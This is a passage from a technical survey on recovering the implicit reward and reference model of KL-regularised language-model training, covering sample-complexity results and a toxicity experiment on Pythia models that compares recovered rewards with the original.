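Finally, the analyst needs two models trained with the same objective but different values of β. The open checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B do not qualify, because the objective changes from stage to stage. A developer who tries several values of β before choosing one produces such models, as Liu and his co-authors did in their sweep.

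Runs that repeatedly reset the reference may also provide these observations. By the β/K rule, the checkpoints after one, two and three rounds on the same reward would be the optima for β, β/2 and β/3 against the initial model. The log ratio between consecutive checkpoints should then be the same in every round, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. DeepSeek could check this for R1-Zero's 26 rounds if it kept the checkpoints, although those rounds probably stopped well short of their optima.

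### How much data recovery needs

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recently studied how quickly a recovered reward improves with more demonstrations when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights, measured only in the directions the data can reveal, falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. A hundred times as many demonstrations would thus reduce the error itself about tenfold. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors when actions have predictable effects, as in text generation, and the reward class contains the right reward.

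Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, do not require the reward to be a weighted sum of features. They first estimate the policy from a long sequence of states and actions, then use a least-squares criterion to choose one of the rewards that fit it. They bound the combined error of both steps. They stress that the criterion only selects a representative and does not show which of these rewards the agent had.

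Both studies take the regulariser as given. If an analyst assumed the wrong reference, more data would improve the estimate of the implicit reward for that reference but would not correct the error from choosing it.

Shehab and colleagues use prior knowledge of the reward in place of more data. Among the rewards that explain the policy, they look for the one that changes least often over time or the one that needs the fewest features. A similar preference for simple rewards would fail if the reference were also unknown, because it would favour a reward of zero with the model itself as the reference.

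### Comparing a recovered reward with a known one

The toxicity experiment by Joselowitz and colleagues is one of the few in which a recovered reward can be checked against the original. They measured the recovered rewards' accuracy and also used them to train the same SFT models again. The table gives the resulting toxicity ratios on one test set (lower is better).

| Reward used in training | Pythia 70M | Pythia 410M |
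|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 0.056 | 0.068 |
| Original reward | 0.042 | 0.061 |
| Recovered from a well-trained model | 0.041 | 0.061 |
| Recovered from a poorly trained model | 0.088 | 0.066 |

The rewards recovered from well-trained models worked about as well as the original, with differences smaller than the variation between random seeds. Recovery depends on the first round of training. In the last row, the reward recovered from the smaller model after poor training classified sentences at chance level and made the new model more toxic than the SFT model.

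These results are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem, because the researchers paired toxic outputs with non-toxic ones and so supplied the distinction that the reward was supposed to reveal. An auditor who did not already suspect that training had targeted toxicity could not have chosen those pairs.

The size of the recovered reward also depended partly on the analysts' settings. They required a minimum gap of 5 between non-toxic and toxic sentences for the smaller model and 10 for the larger, and the average gaps were about 10 and 26. In a simpler test with sentences that ended in a toxic or a harmless adjective, the recovered reward correctly identified 90 per cent of the harmless sentences. It ordered individual sentences much less reliably, with a Kendall's tau of only 0.40, where 1 means that two orderings are identical.

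A small extension of the experiment would test whether one can recover the reference. The researchers had a known reward, a known starting model and a KL penalty, so they would only need to repeat the training with a second KL coefficient. They could then compare the recovered reward with the classifier's scores, and the recovered reference margins with those of the SFT model and of the base model it was fine-tuned from.
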